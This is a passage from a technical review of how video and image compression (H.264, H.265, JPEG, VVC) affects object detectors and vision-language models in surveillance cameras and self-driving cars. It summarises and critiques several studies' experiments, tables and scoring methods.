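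Some patterns in the 2020 experiment look more like deliberate changes than random defects. Secci and Ceccarelli drew two slanting black lines that could overlap the road ahead, and success on the navigation routes fell to 40 per cent. Adding a small black block in the middle, which the model might mistake for an obstacle, lowered success to 36 per cent. If the lines are one pixel wide, they contain fewer than 800 pixels, yet they did much more harm than a regular grid of 1,000 pixels.

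Sensors usually fail along rows or columns, so a pair of slanting lines is an unlikely fault. But the car did worse with five ordinary dead lines than with ten, so their position may matter too. A test that places a dead column only in the centre of the frame could miss the position where it does the most harm, so testers should try many positions across the image.

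## Surveillance video under H.264 compression

Video encoders remove detail deliberately, unlike dead pixels and sensor noise, which damage an image by accident. A surveillance camera that records 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 30 frames per second produces about 750 megabits per second (Mb/s) before compression, even with colour stored at reduced resolution. The network connection may be limited to 1 or 2 Mb/s. Aqqa, Mantini and Shah (2019) report in *Understanding How Video Quality Affects Object Detection Algorithms* that most surveillance cameras use H.264, a standard from 2003. H.264 specifies only how a decoder rebuilds the picture, so two encoders that follow the standard can discard different details.

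### How H.264 encodes a picture

The encoder first separates brightness from colour and halves the width and height of the colour channels, because people see colour in less detail. It then divides the frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which it can split into blocks as small as 4 by 4.

The encoder predicts each block from pixels the decoder will already have. It can extend the pixels above or to the left of the block, or copy a patch from another frame and shift it to follow the motion. It subtracts the prediction from the real block and encodes only the difference, called the residual. A fixed camera records mostly the same background from frame to frame, so many residuals are close to zero. The encoder can mark such blocks as skipped and send almost nothing for them.

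Next, a transform expresses each 4 by 4 residual as a sum of 16 patterns, from a uniform patch to fine stripes and checks, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. Suppose the encoder has predicted plain wall for a block, but a distant pedestrian's leg, two pixels wide and 25 levels darker than the wall, runs down the middle. Every row of the residual is then 0, −25, −25, 0. The transform turns these 16 numbers into two nonzero coefficients and 14 zeros. One is −50, for the block's lower average brightness, and the other is 50, for a dark stripe between two bright ones.

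Quantisation then discards detail. Richardson (2003), in *Transform and quantization*, gives the basic operation. The encoder divides each coefficient Y by a step size and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies it back:

Z = round(Y / step)

Y′ = Z × step

The quantisation parameter (QP) ranges from 0 to 51 and sets the quantisation step, which doubles each time QP increases by 6. The table shows the coefficient of 50 at two QP settings.

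| QP | Step | 50 ÷ step | Rounded | Decoded coefficient | Decoded contrast of the leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8 | 6.25 | 6 | 48 | 24 levels |
| 47 | 144 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | None |

The coefficient of −50 shrinks in the same way. The leg is nearly intact at QP 22, but at QP 47 the decoded video shows plain wall in its place.

This example simplifies the rounding. In the reference software that Richardson describes, the encoder rounds more values down to zero. When it predicts from another frame, it rounds a coefficient to zero unless the coefficient reaches five sixths of a step. At QP 47 that threshold is 120, so the leg would have to be 60 levels darker than the wall.

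The last stage, entropy coding, is lossless. The encoder lists the coefficients from coarse patterns to fine ones and gives common values short codes, so a long run of zeros takes very little space. For this block, it must record two nonzero values and their positions at QP 22, but only that all the coefficients are zero at QP 47.

JPEG works similarly but compresses each picture separately. It applies a cosine transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and usually rounds fine patterns more coarsely than broad ones. A quality setting scales all the rounding steps together. Malvar, Hallapuro and colleagues explain in *Low-Complexity Transform and Quantization in H.264/AVC* that earlier video standards also used an 8 by 8 cosine transform, which decoders could calculate slightly differently. H.264's 4 by 4 transform uses exact whole-number arithmetic instead.

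### Blocks, smears and missing objects

Small objects disappear first because they fill less of a block. If an object 25 levels darker than the wall filled the whole 4 by 4 block, the block's average coefficient would be −100 instead of −50. Plain rounding at a step of 144 would change this to −144, so the object would remain visible but look 36 levels darker than the wall rather than 25.

The encoder rounds each block separately, which creates false edges between them. Suppose two neighbouring blocks are on average 17 and 19 levels brighter than their predictions. Their coefficients are 68 and 76, which decode as 0 and 144, so a difference of two levels becomes a jump of 36. Such edges and flat patches are called block artifacts, and they can turn the soft edge of a lamp's glow into a stepped pattern of squares.

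Fabric, grass and road surfaces produce many small coefficients, and rounding these to zero flattens the texture. Rounding removes sensor noise in the same way. If the noise in a residual has a standard deviation of 4 levels, so do its coefficients. About a third of them stay nonzero with a quantization step of 8, but only about one in a thousand does with a step of 26.

H.264 includes a deblocking filter to hide the false edges that compression creates between blocks. The filter smooths brightness jumps at block boundaries if they fall below a threshold and leaves larger ones, which are more likely to be real edges. The threshold rises with the quantization parameter (QP) because coarser quantization causes bigger jumps. A faint real edge can also fall below the threshold, so the filter may soften the side of a person's leg if it lies on a block boundary.

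Errors can persist because the encoder copies from frames it has already compressed. If it has rounded the leg away, the next prediction also shows plain wall, so the new residual contains the leg and the encoder may round it away again. After a person walks off, a faint trace of them can also remain because it is too weak to trigger a correction.

The encoder keeps its own copy of the decoded video, so it can correct these errors if they become large enough. However, it does not automatically detect data lost on the network. When data is lost, the decoder copies from a damaged frame, and the damage can spread with the motion until the encoder sends a block or frame that does not depend on earlier ones.

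### What CRF controls

Operators often choose a constant rate factor (CRF) instead of a fixed QP. Aqqa and colleagues explain that CRF aims for constant perceived quality by varying QP between frames and accounting for motion. Like QP, CRF runs from 0 to 51 in ordinary H.264 video, but CRF 22 does not give every block a step of 8, as a fixed QP of 22 would.

The encoder can quantize more coarsely where a viewer is less likely to notice the loss, such as in fast motion, but a detector may need the lost detail to find a speeding motorcycle. The same constant rate factor (CRF) also produces different bitrates in different scenes, and a bitrate limit can raise the quantization parameter (QP) further.

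### Fifty surveillance videos

*Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems* (O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues, 2022) measured how far an operator could raise CRF before a detector's performance dropped. The researchers, from the company Kinesense and Trinity College Dublin, collected 50 videos from fixed surveillance, dashboard and body-worn cameras. The footage covered day and night, indoor and outdoor scenes, and varied weather. They labelled 13,924 people, 18,695 vehicles and 1,633 bikes (bicycles and motorcycles) in 5,790 frames.

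They encoded every video at five CRF levels and ran a YOLOv5 detector trained on 229,489 images, some of them surveillance footage. The table gives average results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and VMAF estimates how good a video looks to people on a scale from 0 to 100. As a rough guide, the second column shows the quantization step that H.264 would use if QP equalled CRF.

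| CRF | Step at the same QP | Bitrate (Mb/s) | VMAF | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8 | 2.32 | 96.6 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 26 | 0.63 | 88.2 | 0.90 |
| 37 | 44 | 0.34 | 79.4 | 0.89 |
| 42 | 80 | 0.19 | 67.5 | 0.84 |
| 47 | 144 | 0.12 | 53.2 | 0.76 |

Raising CRF from 22 to 37 cut the bitrate by 85 per cent and lowered F1 by only 0.7 points, from 89.4 to 88.7 out of 100. At these bitrates, a day of video shrinks from 25 gigabytes to 3.7. Raising CRF further to 47 would save another 2.4 gigabytes but lower F1 by about 13 points.

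The slightly higher score at CRF 32 may come from the removal of noise, as O'Byrne and colleagues suggest. The calculation for a step of 26 shows how this could work, but the difference of about half a point could also be due to chance.

F1 at CRF 37 was within 3 per cent of its value at CRF 22 for people, bikes and vehicles alike. It fell for all three classes at CRF 42 and again at CRF 47, most of all for bikes. O'Byrne and colleagues suggest that compression easily destroys a bike's thin parts, while a vehicle keeps its general shape. Bikes make up less than 5 per cent of the labelled objects, and the average across classes is weighted by number of objects, so it is a poor measure of performance on cyclists.

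Compression degraded results most for small objects in every class. Results also varied much more between scenes at CRF 47. Some videos still gave good results, while dark or unevenly lit scenes and fast-moving objects gave poor ones. An operator who chose CRF 37 from the average alone might therefore compress video of a dark car park too heavily.

The detector probably tolerated compression better because it shrank every frame to fit within 544 by 544 pixels. In a 1,920-pixel-wide video, this reduces a 4 by 4 pixel block to about one pixel, so most of the detail inside the block would have been lost anyway. Compression might affect a detector more if it processed frames at full resolution.

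O'Byrne and colleagues also retrained the detector with 22,571 additional images that had simulated motion, compression and overlaid timestamps. They included timestamps because the original detector often missed objects behind text. At CRF 47, retraining raised F1 by only about one point. The new images made up 9 per cent of the training set, so a larger share might have helped more, but no training can recover a leg that compression has replaced with plain wall.

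The paper proposes VMAF as a warning sign, but suggests in different places that detection remains good above 70 or above 80. Five averages are too few to determine the exact limit. Any measure that falls as CRF rises would also appear to track detection in this test, so the test does not show that VMAF can identify which individual videos will fail.

### Why four detectors did much worse in 2019

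Aqqa and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They recorded 30 uncompressed five-minute videos at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, then encoded them at four CRF levels with bitrate limits of 1, 1.5 and 2 Mb/s. They tested four detectors trained on COCO photographs. The table shows how much mAP, measured at an IoU threshold of 0.5, fell compared with uncompressed video.

| Detector | CRF 29, limit 2 Mb/s | CRF 29, limit 1 Mb/s | CRF 35, limit 2 Mb/s | CRF 41, limit 2 Mb/s | CRF 47, limit 2 Mb/s |
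|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 31.5% | 38.7% | 38.2% | 54.0% | 78.2% |
| SSD512 | 16.8% | 23.7% | 25.5% | 42.2% | 69.3% |
| YOLOv3 | 17.9% | 23.0% | 22.6% | 33.9% | 55.4% |
| RetinaNet | 21.8% | 29.3% | 29.1% | 49.0% | 77.7% |

The Dublin detector lost almost none of its score at CRF 37, while the other detectors each lost more than a fifth of theirs at CRF 35, where compression is lighter.

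Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Aqqa and colleagues had no human labels and treated each detector's output on uncompressed video as correct, so their test measures how much compression changes the output. If a detector mistakes a litter bin for a person in the uncompressed video and compression removes the false alarm, O'Byrne's method would count this as an improvement, but Aqqa's would count it as a missed person.

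The mix of objects also matters, because the 2019 score gives equal weight to seven classes, including handbags and backpacks, which are small and hard to detect. The next table gives YOLOv3's AP for the smallest and largest tenth of the objects in each of four classes, under the lightest compression (CRF 29 with a limit of 2 Mb/s) and the heaviest (CRF 47 with a limit of 1 Mb/s).

| Class | Smallest, light | Smallest, heavy | Largest, light | Largest, heavy |
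|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Car | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Truck | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Bicycle | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

For people of medium size, AP fell from 0.95 to 0.79, a loss of 17 per cent. In O'Byrne and colleagues' study, overall F1 fell by 15 per cent between CRF 22 and 47. The measures differ, but the two studies' results for medium-sized people are much closer than their main results suggest. Bicycles were especially vulnerable in both studies.

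The source video also differed. Aqqa and colleagues started with uncompressed recordings, while O'Byrne and colleagues used CRF 22 as their baseline. Cameras like those in the Dublin collection normally compress video before saving it, so their footage may already have lost some detail. The Dublin detector's training on surveillance footage probably helped as well.

The bitrate limits explain only part of the disagreement. At CRF 29, lowering the limit from 2 to 1 Mb/s increased the losses by 5 to 8 percentage points. At CRF 41 and 47, the same change made almost no difference, because the video was already below the limit.

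Most of the errors at heavy compression were missed objects or boxes with low confidence. YOLOv3's mAP was 0.444 at the heaviest setting, and removing every false alarm and ignoring poorly placed boxes would have raised it only to 0.511. Aqqa and colleagues suggest that blurred blocks hid major parts of the smallest objects.

### Filters designed for human viewers

A filter that makes video look better could help a detector or remove details it needs. Fischer and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On Intra Video Coding and In-loop Filtering for Neural Object Detection Networks*, using VVC, a newer codec than H.264. They took 500 uncompressed street images from Cityscapes, compressed them, and ran two detectors on the results, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object.

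VVC has three filters inside its prediction loop. The deblocking filter removes block edges, the second adds small corrections to groups of pixels, and the third adaptively filters the result. Turning off the last two reduced the bitrate needed for the same mAP by 6.4 per cent with Faster R-CNN and 2.9 per cent with Mask R-CNN. When quality was measured by VMAF instead, turning off filters made compression less efficient.

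Deblocking therefore helped the detectors, while the other two filters added more data than their benefit to detection justified. H.264 has a deblocking filter but not the other two, so the result gives no reason to turn deblocking off in H.264. This evidence is indirect because Fischer and colleagues compressed each image separately and did not test how filtered errors carry over from frame to frame.

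The results also show how much a detector's measured tolerance for compression depends on the test. Performance began to fall steadily above QP 17, where the quantization step is only about 4.5, and was too poor for practical use above QP 37. The images started uncompressed, and the score averaged IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so small shifts in a predicted box lowered it. A surveillance system that only needs to detect a person's presence could accept such shifts.

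### Vision-language models and the BLUE study

Some newer surveillance systems use vision-language models, which can describe a scene or answer questions about it. Moderate compression also has little effect on these models' accuracy in many tests. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, encoded videos with H.264 and put 600 multiple-choice questions about them to Qwen2-VL-7B. Accuracy was 61.1 per cent on the original videos and 60.2 per cent at CRF 38.

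The average stayed steady across the compression levels even though some correct answers became wrong and some wrong ones became correct. Lee also replaced the videos with a black screen and found that models could still answer many questions, so those questions can't reveal damage to the picture.

Heavy compression clearly harms performance when the task depends on the image. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine models on still images. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether particular objects are present, heavy JPEG compression reduced a Qwen2.5-VL model's score from 86.2 to 49.9. Retraining on compressed images raised it to 79.4. On SEEDBench, a broader test, the score fell from 73.8 to 60.6, and retraining raised it only to 64.3.

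Zhang and colleagues attribute the recoverable part to the model's unfamiliarity with compressed images and the rest mainly to lost information. Another training method might recover more, so the split is only an estimate. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

Tasks that depend on faint traces can fail at much lighter compression. *VICA* (2026) describes a method for finding the parts of a video that AI has altered. H.264 compression at CRF 23 lowered the method's IoU from 72.7 to 61.4 per cent, although O'Byrne's detector still worked well at much higher CRF levels. *Artic* (2026) similarly reports that models can recognise familiar content at low bitrates but miss small details that the encoder smooths away.

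*BLUE* (Baid, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to save data without compressing people and vehicles more heavily. The method, developed by the company KGraph AI Solutions, stores an image of the background seen by a fixed camera. Before encoding, it replaces unchanged parts of each frame with the stored background. The encoder can then skip these areas instead of using data to encode sensor noise and flicker.

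The researchers compared ordinary video with BLUE video, both encoded with H.265, the successor to H.264, at CRF 28. A Qwen3.6 model described one frame from each clip or event, and a second model scored each description out of ten against human annotations.

| Dataset | Samples | Ordinary H.265 | With BLUE | Reduction in file size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIRAT, outdoor events | 227 | 4.59 | 4.59 | 60–84% |
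| CHAD, unusual human behaviour | 54 | 4.31 | 4.26 | 40–55% |

The average score barely changed despite these large savings. On VIRAT, however, BLUE improved 55 descriptions and worsened 56, so nearly half the individual scores changed. On CHAD, scores fell by about 1.1 points for fights and 1.4 for cycling, and rose by 1.8 for people playing. Each of these groups had only four to eight clips, too few to tell a weakness from chance.

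The comparison doesn't measure the harm from H.265 itself, because it included no uncompressed version. The scores were also low from the start. If the model already gets a scene wrong in ordinary video, further damage may have little effect on its score.

BLUE could also reduce the computation needed to run the model. In ordinary CHAD video, 1.4 per cent of the frames that the encoder predicted from earlier ones were smaller than 5 kilobytes. With BLUE, the share was 53.2 per cent. Baid and colleagues propose skipping the small frames because they assume little has changed in them, and estimate that this would cut the number of model calls by about 53 per cent.

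This method may miss a person in a dark coat against a dark wall. If BLUE wrongly classifies the coat as unchanged background, it erases the person before encoding, and the frame may then be small enough to skip. The study took its test frames from periods when annotators had already marked an event, and did not measure how many events a system would miss if it chose frames by size.

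## Compressed video inside the car and in fleet recordings

A carmaker can compress video at two points. If it compresses the stream between a camera and the car's computer, the computer must work without any lost detail while the car is driving. If it compresses the recordings from its test fleet, the loss affects the models that engineers train on those recordings and the tests they run with them.

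Car cameras usually send uncompressed video over dedicated cables. *The data conundrum* (2021), a University of Warwick study, calls this wiring expensive and heavy. It estimates that a car's perception sensors together produce 3 to 40 gigabits per second (Gb/s), which is difficult for current car networks to carry. One eight-megapixel camera sending 16 bits per pixel at 30 frames per second produces 3.84 Gb/s.

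### Retraining on Motion JPEG

The Warwick researchers tested how well a detector worked on heavily compressed frames. They took 1,950 frames from the KITTI driving dataset, with labels for 8,380 vehicles, and compressed them with Motion JPEG, which stores each frame as a separate JPEG picture. Motion JPEG adds little delay but saves less data than H.264 because it can't reuse data from earlier frames. The compressed versions were 15, 7, 4 and 2 per cent of the original size.

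The researchers retrained a Faster R-CNN detector on the original video and on each compressed version, then tested all five detectors on all five versions. The detector trained on the original video began to lose accuracy when the test video was compressed below about 10 per cent of its original size. The one trained on the version compressed to 7 per cent did better on every test version, including the original, with gains of at most 4 per cent in recall and AP. The researchers had tuned the training settings for uncompressed video and used them for all five detectors, so any bias would have favoured the detector trained on the original video.

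Retraining helped only partly. Every detector the researchers used performed worst on the 2 per cent version, and in one example frame a distant traffic light had disappeared.

*The data conundrum* also infers that false alarms outnumbered missed vehicles, because recall was always higher than AP. This doesn't follow, because AP counts precision as zero beyond the highest recall the detector reaches, so it can never exceed that recall. For example, a detector that found 60 of 100 cars and raised one false alarm would have missed 40 cars, but its AP could still be just below its recall of 0.60.

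### Retraining on H.264 and H.265

The Warwick group, working with the sensor maker onsemi, then repeated the experiment with H.264 (AVC) and H.265 (HEVC). This time it encoded 1,449 KITTI frames, recorded at ten frames per second, with each codec at seven fixed QP settings. It retrained Faster R-CNN on each of the 14 versions and tested every detector on every version. The table shows how much the video shrank.

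| QP | H.264 | H.265 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3:1 | 2:1 |
| 17 | 14:1 | 10:1 |
| 23 | 31:1 | 20:1 |
| 29 | 72:1 | 47:1 |
| 35 | 160:1 | 130:1 |
| 41 | 353:1 | 393:1 |
| 51 | 1,005:1 | 1,277:1 |

When detectors were trained and tested on losslessly encoded video, average precision (AP) for vehicles was about 56 out of 100. AP stayed roughly stable up to a quantisation parameter (QP) of 29 or 35, then fell by as much as 30 per cent. The researchers give different safe limits in different places, from a compression ratio of 160:1 down to a QP of 29. A QP of 29 is the more prudent limit because some detectors were already losing accuracy by QP 35.

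These ratios compare the compressed files with 24-bit colour frames. A 16-bit RAW image contains only two thirds as much data, so the table's 72:1 would be 48:1 for a camera that sends RAW images. If larger frames compressed equally well, the eight-megapixel stream would shrink at 48:1 from 3.84 Gb/s to 80 megabits per second (Mb/s).

Retraining on compressed video raised AP by up to 15 per cent and recall by up to 20 per cent, compared with training on lossless video. A detector trained on one codec also performed better on the other. Training at the same QP as the test video was usually not the best choice. For H.264, a training QP of 29 worked best in most cases, and training above 35 generally brought no benefit.

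The group also reports gains of 2 to 3 per cent on uncompressed video. These are less certain because, for each test version, it compared the ordinary detector with the best of several retrained ones, and the best of several tends to look better partly by luck. Chance differences between training runs may also be large. When both training and testing used lossless video, recall ranged from 60.0 to 61.4 depending on the codecs, although the pictures differed only by tiny rounding errors in the colour conversion. AP varied much less, from 56.05 to 56.19.

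A smaller test with YOLOv5 gave a more modest result. Training at QP 29 made little difference on uncompressed video and raised AP by at most 3 per cent on compressed video. Retraining therefore seems safe for uncompressed video, but is doubtful as a way to improve detection on it.

The experiments scored only vehicles. In the surveillance tests, compression harmed detection of bikes more than detection of larger vehicles, so a compression limit set for cars may be too high for cyclists and pedestrians. The labels were also unreliable. The Warwick group found many frames in which the detector had correctly boxed a car but the label was missing or misplaced, so the correct detection counted as a false alarm.

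Two newer studies of remote driving give reason to test each class and codec separately. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025) reports that H.265 reduced detection far more than H.264 did. *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* (2026) found that the performance of BEVFusion, a camera-LiDAR detector, did not fall evenly as compression increased.

### Compression with a partly obstructed lens

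A detector that copes with compression on clean video may cope less well when the picture is already damaged. Baris, Li and colleagues (2025) tested H.264 compression on images in which simulated patterns covered part of the camera's view, and published the results as *Automotive DNN-Based Object Detection in the Presence of Lens Obstruction and Video Compression*. Vehicle detection was stable on clean video up to a compression ratio of 70:1. With the obstruction added, accuracy fell by 7 to 90 per cent, depending on the conditions.

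Retraining on images with both kinds of damage improved performance by up to 35 per cent, but accuracy still fell by up to 90 per cent when the obstruction affected more than 80 per cent of the pixels.

The obstruction that Baris and colleagues call "noise" is not sensor noise. Related work such as *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* uses "noise factors" for the many things that can degrade a camera's data. Something stuck to the lens hides the same part of the view from frame to frame, so an encoder can copy it using few bits, whereas sensor noise changes with every frame and hides nothing completely. The result is therefore a poor guide to how compression would affect a dark, grainy video.

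It is also hard to tell how much compression contributed to the failures, because the headline figures don't separate its effect from that of the lens. With four fifths of the lens's view affected, most detectors would fail at any bitrate.

### Why noisy video is hard to compress

An encoder can't predict random noise, so the noise ends up in the residual. Copying from the previous frame may even increase it, because that frame has noise of its own. If both frames are equally noisy, the noise in the residual is about 1.4 times as strong as in either frame.

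The next table estimates how much data is needed to record noise in the brightness channel of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel camera at 30 frames per second. It assumes an empty scene, plain rounding and independent Gaussian noise. The last column gives the smallest average amount of data that could record the rounded noise.

| Noise in residual | Quantisation step | Coefficients that are not zero | Data needed for noise |
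|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 8 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.06 Mb/s |
| 4 levels | 8 | 1 in 3 | 77 Mb/s |
| 4 levels | 26 | 1 in 900 | 0.9 Mb/s |

At a quantization step of 8, a fourfold increase in noise multiplies the number of bits needed to encode the noise by more than a thousand. A car's network could not carry that much extra data each time the car entered a tunnel, so an encoder with a bitrate limit would switch to a coarser step, such as 26, to lower the data rate.

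The coarser step also removes faint objects. If the pedestrian's two-pixel-wide leg from the H.264 example were only 6 levels darker than the wall instead of 25, it would produce two coefficients with a strength of 12, three times the noise of 4 levels. The leg runs through several blocks, so a detector with the uncompressed video would have a good chance of finding it. At a step of 26, the H.264 reference encoder sets a coefficient in a predicted frame to zero unless it reaches about 22. Each of the leg's coefficients would reach 22 in fewer than 1 in 100 blocks, so the decoded video would show a clean wall without the leg.

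*The data conundrum* suggests that Motion JPEG may have helped the paper's detectors by filtering out some noise. That is plausible in daylight, when most objects stand out well above the noise and survive the encoder's rounding. At night, however, the encoder can't distinguish the faint image of a person's leg from random noise of the same strength, so it may remove both.

A direct test would involve encoding video from an ordinary camera at several known light levels and running a detector on the results. None of the driving studies discussed here did this. The closest is a 2011 night-vision experiment by Hase, Hintermaier and colleagues, which Sakthi, Kerofsky and colleagues (2024) describe in *Impact of Video Compression Artifacts on Fisheye Camera Visual Perception Tasks*. Compression caused negligible loss in pedestrian detection at 0.5 Mb/s with H.264, while JPEG needed 1 Mb/s. But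 the experiment used a far-infrared camera, which records heat, so a person usually stands out clearly from a cool street even in a dark coat. The result therefore can't be applied to an ordinary camera at night.

### Storing what the fleet records

Recordings are hard to store as well as to transmit. Sakthi and colleagues, from the chip company Qualcomm, say that developing an autonomous driving system requires on the order of exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data, which companies must keep for more than ten years. Video codecs can greatly reduce this volume. *AdaptAV* (2026) describes a system that uploads driving video so that cloud computers can help adapt the car's vision models. H.264 reduced the paper's test data, taken from the Waymo dataset, from 286 gigabytes to 4.2, a ratio of 68:1.

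A model trained on uncompressed images may have to work with compressed ones sent over the car's network. When engineers use stored recordings, they usually train the model on compressed video and then install it in a car whose cameras supply uncompressed images. They may never have the uncompressed originals of those recordings for comparison.

Sakthi and colleagues tested both situations with fisheye cameras, which have lenses so wide that four can cover the whole area around a car. They used YOLOv7 to draw two-dimensional boxes, although they mention that carmakers use such cameras for three-dimensional detection. The images came from WoodScape, recorded by cameras on cars, and FishEye8K, recorded by fixed traffic cameras. In the first test, they trained the detector on uncompressed images and tested it on images compressed at QP 30. "H.265, separate frames" means that the encoder could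 not copy from other frames.

| Test images | WoodScape ratio | WoodScape mAP | FishEye8K ratio | FishEye8K mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1:1 | 38.1 | 1:1 | 29.1 |
| H.265, separate frames | 43:1 | 37.2 | 15:1 | 28.1 |
| H.265 | 51:1 | 35.8 | 89:1 | 27.5 |
| H.264 | 42:1 | 37.2 | 74:1 | 27.9 |

The researchers conclude that compression of at least 10:1 has a negligible effect, and that footage from fixed cameras can be compressed by more than 80:1 with a drop of 1 to 2 per cent, measured in mAP points. A fall from 29.1 to 27.5 is a relative loss of more than 5 per cent, which a carmaker might not consider small.

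The ratios are also a poor guide to ordinary driving video. Copying from earlier frames multiplied the compression of FishEye8K by six, because the cameras never moved. It barely helped with WoodScape, whose published frames are more than a second apart, enough time for a car to drive well past the objects in the previous frame. The gain for video at 30 frames per second from a moving car would probably fall between these two, but Sakthi and colleagues knew of no public fisheye dataset that could test this.

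### What a model learns from compressed recordings

In the second test, the researchers trained YOLOv7 only on compressed WoodScape images and ran it on uncompressed ones. Compressing the training images at QP 20 had almost no effect on mAP, while QP 30 lowered it by 1.1 points from a baseline of 37.9.

At QP 30, mAP fell by 0.6 points in the centre of the frame and by 1.4 near the edges, where a fisheye lens bends and squeezes objects. A carmaker that chose its storage settings from the overall mAP could therefore lose more accuracy than it intended at the edges, which matter when a car is manoeuvring close to people.

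Training on compressed images helped when the test images were also heavily compressed. At a test QP of 40, the detector trained at QP 30 scored 34.0, compared with 33.3 for the one trained on original images. This agrees with the Warwick results, but training on compressed images lowered accuracy on uncompressed images here, while the Warwick group reported a small gain. Part of the difference may be due to WoodScape's labels, which include pedestrians, traffic lights and signs. These are smaller than cars, and compression damages them more easily. The Warwick group's choice of the best retrained detector may explain some of the rest.

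Sakthi's team also looked for a better way to predict fisheye frames. The usual method of shifting small blocks works badly when the lens stretches an object as it moves across the view. If the encoder knows the lens and how the car has moved, it can calculate a curve in the previous frame on which each point must lie. The point's distance from the camera determines where on the curve it is, so the encoder needs to search only a list of distances. This reduced the mean squared prediction error by 34 per cent compared with assuming no motion at all, which is a much weaker baseline than a normal codec. The method assumes a static scene, so it would work less well for a walking pedestrian.

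*Video Compression Effect on a Camera-based Occupancy Prediction Model* (Leppsalu, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, tested a model that combines six camera views into a map of the obstacles around the car, rather than drawing boxes around them. The map covers 52 by 52 metres in half-metre cells. Each cell has a value of 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the value is 1 at an obstacle and falls towards zero in open space.

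Leppsalu recorded 22 minutes of driving in the CARLA simulator, encoded the video in 15 ways with Motion JPEG, H.264 and H.265, and trained a separate model on each version. The score, where lower is better, was a validation loss that combines errors in the obstacle map and in a second map of what the cameras can see.

| Training and validation video | Data rate per camera | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
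| Uncompressed | – | 1.14 |
| Moderate compression, all three codecs | 2.5 to 7.5 Mb/s | 1.10 to 1.35 |
| H.264 and H.265 at CRF 51 | 0.05 to 0.19 Mb/s | 2.01 to 2.21 |

Moderate compression did little harm, and the best model was trained on Motion JPEG at 3.5 Mb/s. Halving the colour resolution, as most codecs do, did not consistently reduce accuracy. Each version had only one training run, so small differences could easily be due to chance. No versions fell between 0.19 and 2.5 Mb/s, so the experiment can't show at what bitrate the loss starts to rise.

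Even the models trained at CRF 51 produced recognisable maps, but these were less stable, and walls seemed to bend from one frame to the next. A planner that relies on a steady map could react to movement that isn't there, and a score calculated frame by frame would not reveal the problem. The loss could also hide missed pedestrians, because each one fills only one or two of the map's 10,816 cells.

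Leppsalu used simulated video to keep sensor noise out of the comparison. This isolates the effect of compression, but it leaves out the noise that makes real night video so hard to compress. Leppsalu also notes that nuScenes and Waymo supply only JPEG images, so tests on those datasets start from pictures that have already lost some detail. Leppsalu trained and ran each model on the same kind of video, which is realistic for a car that compresses its live stream but not for one that compresses only its recordings.

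Beamr, which sells video compression, has published tests on newer models. In *Stress-Testing ML-Safe Compression on 3D Object Detection*, Tomarov and Nissim of Beamr report that the company's compression left a 3D object detector's performance "substantially intact". For *Improving Depth Model Robustness to Video Data Compression* (2026), Beamr retrained Depth Anything V2, which estimates distance from a single image, so that its output on compressed driving video would match the original model's output on uncompressed video.

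Beamr says that this did not compromise performance on uncompressed video. Its evidence is that the retrained model's output on such video remained more than 70 per cent similar to the original model's. That leaves room for considerable change, and a similarity score doesn't measure whether the output got better or worse. Beamr has a commercial interest in both results.

### Recordings used for testing

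Engineers also replay recordings to test new driving software, and compression can make these tests unreliable even when it improves detection. For example, the software might mistake a bush for a car in the original video but not in the compressed version, where the bush is blurred. The software would then pass a test that it should have failed.

Steinhauser, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Matters*, count an altered image as valid only if the model produces the same output as on the original, including any mistakes. They altered 2,126 KITTI images in three ways: compressing them with JPEG, compressing them with a neural network that rebuilds pictures from learned patterns, and replacing them with computer-generated copies of the same scenes. They ran YOLO11m, a fairly recent detector, and Mask2Former, a segmentation model, on all of them.

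Every alteration failed the strict test, including JPEG at quality 90, which reduced the images to about a sixth of their size. The results for small objects varied most. Requiring identical output is probably too strict for practical use, and Steinhauser and colleagues suggest adding confidence intervals. Their result is still a reason for a carmaker to keep some uncompressed recordings for final tests, even if it trains its models on compressed ones.

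### Can image-quality scores predict the loss?

Running every detector on every compression setting takes time, so it would help to predict detection performance from the images alone. *Correlating traditional image quality metrics and DNN-based object detection* compared 17 image quality scores with a detector's AP on increasingly compressed images. Several scores had correlations with AP above 0.7. IW-SSIM and DSS, which compare the compressed image with the original, exceeded 0.9. BRISQUE, which needs no original, exceeded 0.97 after the researchers retrained it on compressed images.

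These correlations are much higher than the 0.22 that Wang, Zhang and Lin found between the usual decibel score and detection accuracy, but the two studies probably measured different things. AP normally describes a whole set of images, so the Warwick correlations most likely compare compression levels. If so, they have the same weakness as the VMAF result from the surveillance tests, where any measure that worsened with compression would have looked like a good predictor.

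Across the five compression levels that O'Byrne and colleagues used, the detector's F1 score has a correlation of about 0.9 with VMAF and about −0.8 with CRF, although CRF is only a setting the operator chooses and contains no information about any particular picture.

Steinhauser and colleagues used newer models and more varied alterations, and found weaker correlations. The table shows three of their ten scores. PSNR is the usual decibel score, and LPIPS compares two pictures by the responses they produce inside a neural network. Its correlations are negative because LPIPS rises as the pictures become less alike.

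| Score | Detection, mAP | Small objects, mAP | Detection, F1 | Segmentation, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| SSIM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
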